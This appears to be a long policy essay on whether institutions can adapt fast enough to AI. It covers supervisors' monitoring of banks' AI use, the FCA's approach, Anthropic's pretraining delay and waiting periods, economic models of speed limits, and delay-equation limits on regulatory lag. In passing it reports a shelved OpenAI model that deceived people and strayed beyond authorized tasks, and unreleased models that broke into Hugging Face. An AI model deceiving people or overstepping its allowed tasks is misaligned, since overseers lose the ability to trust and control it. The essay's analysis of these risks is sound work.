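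Most of the common uses were internal. About 79% of firms were at least testing AI to automate routine processes, and 75% to write software. Uses closer to a bank's financial health were less common, with 57% at least testing AI to detect fraud and 54% to estimate the risk that borrowers won't repay.

In an article for S&P Global, Fernández, Charnay and colleagues found a similar pattern among banks alone. They analysed transcripts from 550 banks over the three years to October 2025. About 43% of the banks used AI internally, but only 9% used it with customers. Both shares could be too low, because the transcripts include only what banks chose to mention.

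The surveys give less detail about how much AI decides by itself. In 2024 the Bank of England found that three quarters of British financial firms used AI. The firms described only 2% of their uses as fully autonomous and rated 16% as highly important to their business. Those figures predate most AI agents, and autonomy has probably risen since.

So far, the objection describes finance fairly well. Firms use AI widely but seldom let it make important decisions alone. Software engineering is a partial exception, because 42% of firms in the Cambridge survey had fully deployed AI for it. A bank that never lets a model approve payments may still let one write the program that approves them. The Cambridge researchers warn that AI now produces so much code so quickly that manual review is becoming less effective.

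Firms also depend on the same few suppliers. About 63% had built internal processes on models from outside companies. OpenAI supplied 76% of firms, Google 57% and Anthropic 35%, and many firms used more than one. The three largest cloud providers served over 80% of firms.

If firms chose their suppliers independently, two firms picked at random would both use OpenAI 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76). But this doesn't show how much would break if OpenAI's models failed, because a firm that drafts emails with ChatGPT counts the same as one that needs a model to screen every payment. To measure systemic risk, supervisors would need to know which functions rely on each supplier and how long a firm could manage without it.

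### What supervisors can see

In the Cambridge survey, only 24% of authorities (28 of the roughly 120 that answered the question) collected data on how widely firms used AI. Even fewer collected data on the ways AI could spread trouble from one firm to another.

| Subject | Collect data now | Plan to within two years | No plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| How widely firms use AI | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 37% | 45% |
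| AI-related cyber risks and defences | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| AI-driven fraud and disinformation | 9% | 42% | 50% |
| AI-driven correlations between markets | 5% | 37% | 57% |

The last row matters for herding. Only six authorities were looking for signs of it.

The 24% figure gives every authority equal weight, whether it oversees a dozen small banks or a global financial centre. More than half of the 130 authorities were in emerging or developing economies, and only two were in North America. The situation is therefore probably better in the largest markets, though the survey can't show by how much.

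Still, the result complicates the normal-technology argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say the adoption rate would show whether regulators were running out of time, but three quarters of these authorities don't measure it. If every authority that plans to collect the data did so, 57% would be collecting it by about the start of 2028. Until then, many supervisors could have a long recognition lag even if firms adopted AI slowly.

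Supervisors also use AI less than the firms they oversee. Fernández and colleagues draw on a 2025 survey of 148 authorities. The Cambridge SupTech Lab, which studies technology for supervisors, conducted the survey with the consultancy Digital Transformation Solutions. One of the article's writers works for the consultancy, which owns a platform for governments and has a commercial interest in the subject.

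| Measure | Financial firms | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| AI in use beyond the pilot stage (Cambridge Centre) | 40% | 20% |
| AI agents at the pilot stage or beyond (Cambridge Centre) | 52% | about 28% |
| Generative AI in full or sustained use (Fernández and colleagues) | 30% | 2% |
| Documented AI strategy (Fernández and colleagues) | 42% | 18% |

Firms are ahead of supervisors by a factor of two on the first measure and by a factor of 15 on the third. The third measure covers only generative AI and sets a stricter standard for authorities, which had to report sustained use with continuous improvement to count as adopters. The surveys all show that supervisors are behind, but the size of the gap depends on the question asked.

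Supervisors use AI less than firms do, but their weaker understanding of it may matter more. In the 2025 survey, 54% of authorities reported that they could not adequately assess or oversee AI tools and models. Fernández and colleagues don't think supervisors need to match firms' technology, since supervisors can also require independent audits and enforce rules on how firms manage their models. But supervisors still need to know enough about AI to judge the quality of an audit.

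In the Cambridge survey, authorities most often used AI to look for market abuse. About 31% were testing or using it for this, compared with 20% for monitoring systemic risk. Only 4% had fully deployed a system-wide monitoring tool.

48% of authorities said a lack of training held them back, 47% named a shortage of skilled people, 46% poor data and 45% inadequate technology. Fernández and colleagues point out that supervisors have to explain and legally defend their decisions, which rules out some models. Many supervisors also have old computer systems and rigid purchasing rules.

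Money alone won't remove these obstacles quickly. World Bank staff, in a contribution to the Cambridge report, describe authorities in developing countries that use generative AI for more than drafting and summarising. Most of these authorities had been experimenting with various kinds of AI for six to eight years. An authority that starts in 2026 may need less time because newer models are easier to use, but it will still have to organise its data and train its staff.

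The authorities that use AI have saved a lot of time on particular tasks. Italy's securities regulator uses it to look for misleading environmental claims in bond documents, and this has cut the analysis from four hours to ten minutes. A central bank interviewed by Fernández and colleagues uses an AI agent to help assess risks at the firms it supervises, and reviews that took a week now take less than a day.

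### Supervising without waiting for new rules

In a June 2026 speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said legislation "will never keep up" with technology. He said the FCA will still need detailed rules in some areas, but in others "traditional rule-making simply won't work anymore".

Rathi's first alternative is to act under existing powers without waiting for a new law. His example is "buy now, pay later" loans, which let shoppers spread the cost of a purchase. Britain took about six years to bring these loans under the FCA's full supervision, but the FCA intervened sooner. In 2022, for example, it used general consumer law to get four lenders to change unfair contract terms.

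The FCA also expects to use its market-wide powers more often, including its competition powers. These let it deal with problems that no single firm has caused, such as dependence on one supplier. Rathi called Britain's rules for critical third parties "more important than ever". They let the Treasury designate a supplier whose failure would threaten financial stability, and financial regulators can then oversee it directly. The EU has a similar law, but Fernández and colleagues note that it does not cover every developer of AI models.

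The plan also includes using AI agents as a "first responder" to monitor wholesale markets, from which the FCA receives a billion rows of data a day. In October, Rathi suggested that agents could also help staff review cases and find gaps in intelligence, while people would still make the difficult judgments, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026).

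This would shorten the recognition lag, but that lag is often not the longest part of the delay. At Silicon Valley Bank, 16 months passed between the supervisors' findings and the run. If an AI agent had cut one of their reviews from a week to a day, it would have saved about 1% of that time. Faster analysis would have made a bigger difference only if it had given supervisors enough confidence to act sooner.

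Rathi also wants the FCA to practise more "stewardship", which means guiding firms through technological change and working with them to understand new risks. The FCA would help banks share intelligence about attacks without breaking competition law. Stewardship can happen much faster than lawmaking, but it depends on firms' cooperation. A firm that profits from a risky use of AI has little reason to report it early, so the FCA would also need to be willing to use its binding powers.

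FCA officials have taken different positions on whether Britain needs new legislation. In July, Sheldon Mills, who led an FCA review of AI in retail finance, called for Britain to consider whether general-purpose models need regulation, since people now use them to make financial decisions (Stanciuc, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*, 2026). In October, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, ruled out campaigning for a change in the law (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). The two positions are compatible if the government takes up the question itself. If it doesn't, the FCA will be using its powers over financial firms to manage risks that begin at AI companies.

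Meanwhile, officials' warnings grew sharper. In October Rathi said AI's unprecedented pace had magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse (Investment Week, *FCA chief*, 2026). In November Cornelia Holthausen of the European Central Bank warned that rapid advances in technology posed multiple risks to financial stability (Central Banking, *AI may be going too far, too fast*, 2026). Neither official treats slow adoption by banks as enough protection.

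### Who has to adopt AI before it does harm?

Some dangers arise only after many banks or other firms have adopted AI. AI systems that manage banks' cash can't start a run together until many banks have them, and trading agents can't all sell at once until many firms use them. Slow adoption gives supervisors time to prepare for these dangers.

Attackers, by contrast, can use AI against a bank that has none. They don't have to get a purchasing department's approval or prove to a regulator that their tools are reliable, and they lose little when an attempt fails. Attacks by people using AI agents rose in autumn 2026, and the rise did not depend on how quickly banks were adopting AI.

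Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the AI model, for example in email filters, secure software and staff training, and that AI often helps defenders more than attackers. Placing defences there makes sense because a model often can't distinguish a marketer's request for an email from a fraudster's. But banks have to adopt these defences, and the caution that delays an AI system for lending decisions can also delay one that finds and repairs security flaws. Slow adoption therefore leaves a bank more exposed to an attacker who moves quickly.

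Shared suppliers cause a different problem, because they can change many banks' models at once. Suppose 20 banks start using the same model, one every three months. A chart would show slow adoption, with the last bank joining almost five years after the first, but the supplier can change the model for all 20 in an afternoon. A mistake in the new version would reach every bank, including those that spent a year testing the old one.

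The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 showed how suddenly a model can become unavailable. The order came three days after the model's release, so few banks could have come to depend on it. If a similar order had covered a model banks had used for years, they would have needed a replacement the same evening.

Some dangers don't depend on customers adopting a model. OpenAI had not released the models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor assume in their essay that risk comes mainly from deployment. The break-in is a clear exception, although the damage was far from systemic.

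Even so, internal checks do slow banks' adoption of AI for high-stakes uses. Before a bank uses AI to approve loans, its purchasing staff examine the supplier's security and negotiate who pays if the model fails. Staff who did not build the model then test it on past loans, preferably including some from a recession, and check whether it treats similar applicants alike. The bank may also run the model alongside its existing method for several months before relying on it. These steps can easily take longer than the interval between two generations of AI models.

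Liability gives banks a reason to take these checks seriously, and regulators can strengthen or weaken it. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of authorities wanted financial firms to bear primary responsibility for their AI, compared with 18% of the firms themselves and 16% of AI suppliers. If banks could pass most of the responsibility to suppliers, they would have less reason to test thoroughly and would probably adopt AI faster.

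Competition also pushes banks to adopt AI faster. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that firms will keep a person approving every AI decision, because the person tends to start approving decisions without checking them, or the firm loses business to a less careful rival. Danielsson and Uthemann expect the same in banks' cash management. Regulators who count on slow adoption would therefore have to keep enforcing the checks that slow it, even as banks see their competitors move faster.

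## Anthropic's 2026 training delay and the case for speed limits

If institutions can't adapt quickly enough, the alternative is to slow AI development. Banks' caution slows some uses of AI, but it doesn't stop developers from building more capable models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed a law to slow the whole industry and described what Anthropic was already doing.

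### What Anthropic is slowing

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei says that no safety or security incident caused the delay, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

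Constantin reports that Anthropic is also holding its newest models back from the general public until it has better misuse classifiers, which detect and block harmful requests.

The third measure concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. After training a model that goes beyond the current frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable successors. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that an agency could extend.

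The release pause contributes most to the preparation window, though Anthropic can still use the model internally. The training delay postpones the model's creation, so during those weeks no one can steal it or lose control of it.

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. This may slow its progress more than the training delay does, because it leaves fewer people doing capabilities research.

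Two months earlier, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

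OpenAI had better evidence for a delay than Anthropic did, because it had a finished model and test results that showed what was wrong with it. But shelving a finished model can't prevent accidents during its development, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. A delay before training can prevent such accidents if the company uses the time to make its controls safer.

### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

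The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic would therefore make up about 94% of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

The figure is so small because the estimate assumes that research and development continue during the delay. Researchers can test better methods, train existing models further and use those models as research assistants. The training run that starts in January then benefits from what they have learned.

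Imagine a run that needs 90 days to reach a certain ability. During a delay of 42 days, researchers find improvements that cut the computation needed by 40%. The later run reaches the same ability after 54 days, so it arrives only six days late. (These numbers are invented and are not from the AI Futures Project's model.)

A repeated wait has more effect than a single delay because it delays the use of each new AI model in building the next. But researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would postpone superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a stricter measure that would let developers use only 15%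 of their computing power for capabilities research. The table gives both papers' figures and Lifland's.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
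| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | Rapid self-improvement of AI | about 1 year |

These estimates are not independent, since most come from the same model of AI progress and Larsen also belongs to the AI Futures Project. Lifland describes the figures for the 60- to 90-day wait as medians with high uncertainty. The group also wants much stronger measures, and in July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Still, the reasoning behind the small figure is sound, because delaying one stage of development slows overall progress only a little if the other stages continue.

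The estimate also covers only the timing of dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, that protection is useful even if the next model is only two days late.

### What waiting can teach

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) model when it is worth slowing the adoption of a technology that raises productivity wherever firms adopt it but might also cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back. Society learns more about the risk over time, which is a reason to adopt slowly.

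An example shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose a technology is worth 10 to society if it is safe and −30 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 20%. Adopting it at once is worth, on average, 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Now suppose waiting a year would reveal whether it is safe but reduce the gain from 10 to 9. Waiting is worth, on average, 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, because society never adopts the harmful version.

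If society could instead adopt the technology at once and abandon it after a year, with harm of only 3, immediate adoption would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4, slightly more than waiting.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt a technology like AI gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt it more slowly when it improves faster, because a failure would do more damage. Firms adopt it too quickly if other people bear part of the damage.

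In this model, society learns about a technology's risks as time passes, regardless of how much people use it. That fits some AI risks, such as those researchers can study in a laboratory. Others appear only when many people or companies use a system, and a society that waits may learn little about them.

### A cap that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines learning by waiting with learning from use. In its model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. Scaling up can mean either developing the technology or deploying it. Nobody knows at first whether the technology is good or bad, but a larger scale is always better for society if it is good and always worse if it is bad.

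The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It may gain more than society does from a success, or suffer less from a failure, so it is more willing to take risks. But it never profits from a technology that harms society.

Suppose each unit of scale benefits society by 1 per year if the technology is good and harms it by 2 per year if the technology is bad. The chance that it is bad is 30%, the maximum scale is 10, and using the technology for a year at a scale of at least 2 reveals whether it is good or bad. The firm receives the full gain from a good technology but bears only half the harm from a bad one. The table shows the expected totals over two years.

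| Scale in year 1 | Scale in year 2 | Value to society | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 if good, 2 if bad | 6 | 7.2 |

Starting small is best for society because it reveals the danger while limiting the damage, but the firm would rather go straight to a scale of 10. A regulator can therefore cap the scale at 2 in the first year, then raise the cap to 10 if the evidence is good or keep it at 2 if the evidence is bad. A permanent cap of 2 would lose most of the benefit.

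Under what Koh and Sanguanmoo call an adaptive speed limit, the regulator works out how it would scale the technology if it were in charge, using only what it knows, and makes that path the upper limit. They prove in their first theorem that no other rule, including a tax, offers a better guarantee in the worst case, no matter what the firm knows or how much more risk it is willing to take than society is.

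In the worst case, the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, so no rule can do better than the regulator's own choice. A firm that knows more may choose to stay below the cap. Because the firm wants to expand more than society wants it to, any reason strong enough to hold the firm back is also strong enough for society to want restraint. In the example, a firm that privately learned the technology was bad would choose a scale of zero.

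The second theorem applies if the technology can have only a finite number of scales. It shows that, of the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later have reason to replace. Some of the others push the firm towards the limit, and the regulator would later do better by removing that pressure.

The theorems support revisable limits more strongly than they support any particular limit on AI today. Such limits protect against the worst case, so a regulator that knew a lot about a firm might do better on average with another rule. Irreversibility also applies to some parts of AI more than others. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but the Fable 5 order showed that a company can switch off a closed model within hours. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments was premature, and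 say the world may still be some distance from needing action.

By their standard, Anthropic's fixed 14-day wait is only partly adaptive, because Anthropic may lengthen it but has published no rule for doing so. Amodei's proposed law comes closer to that standard, because an agency could extend the wait as evidence came in.

### Would competitors slow down?

Koh and Sanguanmoo model one firm, so their theorems don't cover a race. Amodei writes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company with a three-month lead stopped completely for six weeks, it would lose almost half of that lead. A less careful rival might then have the most capable model.

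This is presumably why Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay by itself but wants a law for anything longer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds that indefensible because he thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its competitors do.

Rivals have shown some signs that they would accept common limits. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed limits that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI better. But a favourable response is not a commitment, and no competitor has adopted Anthropic's waiting period.

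Karpf objects that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace it wants to help set, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. After Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to pause, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) made the related point that a pause is convenient for a company whose existing products would keep earning billions. This conflict of interest is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are a bad idea.

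American law could bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, which would fit within the lead Amodei describes. The 15% cap would delay it by a year, which could use up the whole lead. Amodei wants to protect the lead through chip export controls, and better security for model weights would help by making them harder to steal.

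Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would require an agreement with China. The case for a long American slowdown therefore depends on China's consent, unlike the case for a short one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries don't trust each other.

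### What the delay would cost

Slower development also postpones benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He also calls well-built AI one of the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Delaying the next model for finding software flaws could leave defenders worse off if attackers' tools kept improving.

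The harm a delay does depends on what it restricts. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only research into more capable models, so the company can use a new model for security work from the first day. It could also give the model to selected defenders during the release pause, as it did with Mythos Preview in April.

Limiting capabilities research can increase the use of today's models. In an illustration by Larsen and Dean, a developer cuts capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its computing power. The share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the shares for safety filters and other research also rise. People would be able to use existing models more, but they would wait longer for better ones.

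If the two-to-three-day estimate is right and the training delay hardly postpones dangerous capabilities, it probably hardly postpones cures either. A measure that delayed dangerous capabilities by a whole year would probably postpone cures for much longer, and its supporters would have to show that the extra safety was worth it.

### What would a regulator measure?

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator can see the technology's scale, but for AI, it isn't obvious what to measure. Pachocki suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Lower values usually indicate a more capable model.

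*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki acknowledges. Perplexity figures from different companies are hard to compare, they don't measure what a model can do, they don't reflect improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game the measure. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never used the letter "z", which would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was.

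Larsen and Dean prefer to limit computing power. They propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computers and that independent auditors check the figures. Chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity, so they are harder to hide than a training method. But auditors would still have to decide what counts as capabilities research, and a fixed cap would become less strict as researchers learned to do more with the same computing power. The EU's training threshold has the same weakness, which is another reason to revise a cap regularly.

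A waiting period is harder to check, because outsiders can't see which model an employee is using. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the training delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage. Amodei's answer to such doubts is to have independent evaluators inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has started working with some. They will reassure the public only if they can publish what they find, but Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's autumn study.

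### Who would use the extra time?

Koh and Sanguanmoo's results still hold if a bad technology can become safe over time, for example because researchers find safeguards or governments write better rules. Waiting then has a benefit besides learning, but only if somebody does this work.

Even a real delay of 126 days would be too short for most new legislation, though regulators could take some measures under existing powers in that time, such as the circuit breakers the SEC approved 35 days after the flash crash. Larsen and Dean doubt that even a year would be enough by itself and want governments to use the time to agree on a more lasting policy.

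A legal speed limit would also have to come from the institutions whose slowness is the problem. Amodei's proposal needs an act of Congress, and AI would keep advancing while Congress debated it. The AI Futures Project replies that the US government could already require companies to slow down, with little preparation. The order against Fable 5 supports this, since it took only three days, but lawyers disputed whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue it. Voluntary measures can begin sooner, and they let companies and evaluators test whether a waiting period works before it becomes law.

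One way to make sure somebody uses the time is to end a delay only when a particular job is done. Anthropic's release pause lasts until its misuse classifiers improve, and Pachocki's limits would last until developers reached a concrete milestone in monitoring. Each week of waiting costs a developer money, so it has a reason to finish the work, but also to declare it finished too early. A supervisor that hasn't hired its specialists loses nothing when the delay ends, so governments would need their own deadlines.

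## How fast institutions would need to adapt

How short such deadlines must be depends on how quickly a danger grows and how long an institution takes to react. The table compares the seven cases, and each lag is for the lasting measure named in brackets. The flash crash, bank run and AI Act cases began before capable AI agents existed.

| Case (lasting measure) | Event speed | Recognition lag | Decision lag | Implementation lag | AI's part in the danger | Outcome |
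|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 (first circuit breakers) | 36 minutes | Same day | 35 days | 1 day planned | None | Prices recovered the same day |
| Bank runs, 2023 (action on SVB's liquidity) | 1 to 2 days | Unclear start, ended November 2021 | 16 months, unfinished when the run began | Not reached | None | Three banks failed, runs stopped within days |
| Software flaws (CISA's three-day deadline) | Attack 7 days before the patch, 2025 average | About 10 months from the end of 2023 | 20 months | 6 months | Small until 2025, larger since autumn 2026 | Organisations fully fixed 26% of catalogued flaws in 2025 |
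| Claude Mythos Preview (executive order 14409) | No crisis yet | 0 days | 56 days | At least 60 days | Main cause | No known systemic damage |
| General-purpose models (EU AI Act) | No single event | 30 months | 18 months | At least 26 months | Main cause | Enforceable, but may not cover accidents in testing |
| Banks' use of AI (monitoring by supervisors) | No crisis yet | Still running at about three quarters of authorities | Mostly not begun | Mostly not begun | Main cause | No known crisis |
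| Faster AI research (Anthropic's training delay) | No crisis yet | Up to 3 months | 2 to 3 months | None | Main cause | Dangerous capabilities postponed by an estimated 2 to 3 days |

Emergency responses were quick. Chicago's exchange software paused trading at the worst moment of the flash crash, officials rescued SVB's depositors over a weekend, and the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release. Lasting changes took from five weeks to more than six years.

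The longest part of the delay varied by case. At SVB, it was mainly the decision. For general-purpose models in the EU, it was recognition if the delay is measured from the release of GPT-3, but implementation if measured from the release of ChatGPT.

The fastest events in the table involved the least AI. No event caused mainly by AI has yet made a whole system fail, so the table shows how quickly institutions react to AI but not how quickly an AI-driven crisis would unfold.

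Lasting changes came fastest when somebody had already done most of the work. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for the American government, had planned to make its new rules on software flaws compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA issued its directive, FedRAMP moved the deadline forward to 7 December 2026 and the end of the grace period to March 2027. It could do this because it had published a first version of the rules in August 2025 and tested them with suppliers from February to May 2026.

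### How much AI grows during a delay

During a delay of T months, a quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of

2^(T/d).

The AI Act took 63 months to go from proposal to enforcement. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, the time horizon of frontier models would double nine times in that period, growing 512-fold. CISA's directive is fully in operation eight months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. At a doubling time of four months, the time horizon would double twice in that period, growing fourfold.

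These growth factors are very sensitive to the doubling time, d. Breeden put it at around four months by 2024. If it fell from seven months to four at the start of that year, growth over the AI Act's 63 months would be about 5,000-fold instead of 512-fold. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. At 89 days, growth over the eight months after Mythos would be almost sevenfold. METR's older set of tasks gave 109 days for models since 2024, which would make it less than fivefold.

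Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence that progress has sped up on three of four measures of AI capability. It fitted several kinds of curve to each measure and checked how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Models that reason at length before answering drove the acceleration.

When the growth factor is large, a rule may be very outdated by the time it arrives, but a rule that does not depend on how capable models are can still work. For example, a list of dangerous abilities needs revision when the time horizon doubles, but a duty to report accidents does not.

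### The longest delay that still works

Institutions react more than once, so how much a danger grows during a single delay doesn't determine whether they can control it. Engineers use delay equations to study repeated, late reactions. In these equations, the rate of change depends on conditions at an earlier time.

Let x(t) be the size of a danger that grows at rate a if nobody acts. An institution reduces it in proportion to its size τ months earlier, where τ is the sum of the three lags and k is the strength of the response:

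x′(t) = a x(t) − k x(t − τ).

Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, show that no k can bring x down to zero unless aτ is below 1. They derive this from an established theorem about a fixed k. Their paper concerns physical processes such as the spread of heat, so applying the result to institutions is only an illustration.

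A danger that doubles every d months has a growth rate of a = ln 2/d, so the delay must satisfy

τ < 1/a = d/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 d.

The limit is 5.8 months for a doubling time of four months and 10.1 months for a doubling time of seven.

An example shows where the limit comes from. At a doubling time of four months, the growth rate a is about 17% a month. Suppose the institution sets k equal to a, which would hold a constant danger in place, but the danger then drifts upwards by 1% a month. If the lag is eight months, the institution is responding to a level about 8% below the present one, so its response falls short by 8% of 17%, or 1.4% a month. This shortfall is larger than the original drift, so the drift speeds up. With a lag of four months, the shortfall is only 0.7% a month, which is less than the drift, so the drift fades.

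A stronger response would close the shortfall, but it overshoots when the lag is long. Similarly, if a shower has a long pipe, you keep turning up the heat while the water is still cold, and then it gets too hot.

Suppose a danger starts at 100 and doubles every four months if unchecked, and the institution responds with a lag of five months, so its first response takes effect in month five. If k is twice a, the danger peaks at about 242 and reaches zero shortly after month 12. But the institution is then still responding to the month-seven level of about 236, so the equation falls to −258 by month 15, and the swings keep growing. The negative values can represent restrictions that still block useful work after the threat has gone, though danger cannot literally be negative. The institution later reacts to this excess by relaxing too far.

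If k is only 1.1 times a, the response eventually brings the danger under control, but the danger first climbs to about 375. A peak that high may be unacceptable if the harm is irreversible.

The formula in Kunisch and Rodrigues's paper gives the longest lag that works for each strength of response.

| Response strength k | Longest lag if d is 4 months | Longest lag if d is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
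| 1.1a | 5.4 months | 9.5 months |
| 1.5a | 4.3 months | 7.6 months |
| 2a | 3.5 months | 6.1 months |
| 3a | 2.5 months | 4.4 months |

An institution that is barely fast enough has to respond mildly and accept slow results, because a forceful response makes things worse unless the institution is quick.

The relevant lag is the time each adjustment takes, which may be much shorter than the time it took to create the institution's powers. For example, the EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act took just over eight months, which is within the limit for a seven-month doubling time but over the limit for a four-month one. Designating a single model as posing systemic risk could be even faster. CISA's eight months also fall between the two limits, but once the directive is in full operation, agencies will respond to the most urgent flaws in days.

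### What would relax the limit

The calculation assumes that the danger grows as fast as AI capability, which nobody has shown. If capability doubles every four months but the danger doubles every eight, the limit is 11.5 months instead of 5.8. Capability also varies by task. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and an institution only has to deal with the tasks that threaten its own system.

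A danger can also grow in ways that a given response doesn't affect. According to Verizon data cited in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026), about 31% of breaches now begin with an exploited flaw, the most common way in. Faster patching would do little directly to prevent the other 69%.

Institutions can avoid much of the problem of delay by anticipating change. Kunisch and Rodrigues compensate for delay with a predictor, which bases the response on where the system will be when the response takes effect. The predictor needs an estimate of the present state and a model of how the state changes, and for AI the model is the weak part. An institution that expects a seven-month doubling time prepares for 2.2-fold growth over eight months. If the doubling time is actually four months, it faces fourfold growth, and its preparations cover only about 55% of what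 is needed.

One of FedRAMP's rules lets suppliers prepare for better attack tools without forecasting them. Suppliers have to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence that it can't be automated, so they don't have to notice that attackers' tools have improved before acting. The drawback is that suppliers will do some urgent work on flaws that nobody could have attacked automatically.

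Resilience also helps, but a one-off improvement only delays the danger, while a continuing one can slow its growth. If defenders halve a danger that doubles every four months, it is back to its earlier level four months later. If ongoing work halves its growth rate, the doubling time becomes eight months and the longest workable delay doubles. If that work reduces the growth rate to zero, the limit on delay disappears. For example, clearing a backlog of patches is a one-off improvement, while automatic updates keep helping as new flaws appear.

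Limiting a system's exposure can also be faster than repairing it. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that federal agencies can meet CISA's deadline by disabling vulnerable equipment or taking it off the internet. According to Inside Privacy, disconnecting a system can also change the deadline that applies to it. An agency that can do without a server for a week therefore has more time to test the patch.

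The takeover arrangements Breeden proposed for banks, modelled on Ukraine's 2022 "Power Banking" programme, are another form of resilience. They reduce the damage from an attack and give the authorities longer to respond, although they don't slow attackers down.

### An instrument for each time scale

The delay limit concerns dangers that grow over months. An event that lasts minutes needs a response that already exists.

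| Time available | Instrument | What has to exist beforehand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to hours | Automatic rule | A measurable trigger, a fixed action and an end | Price bands, trading halts |
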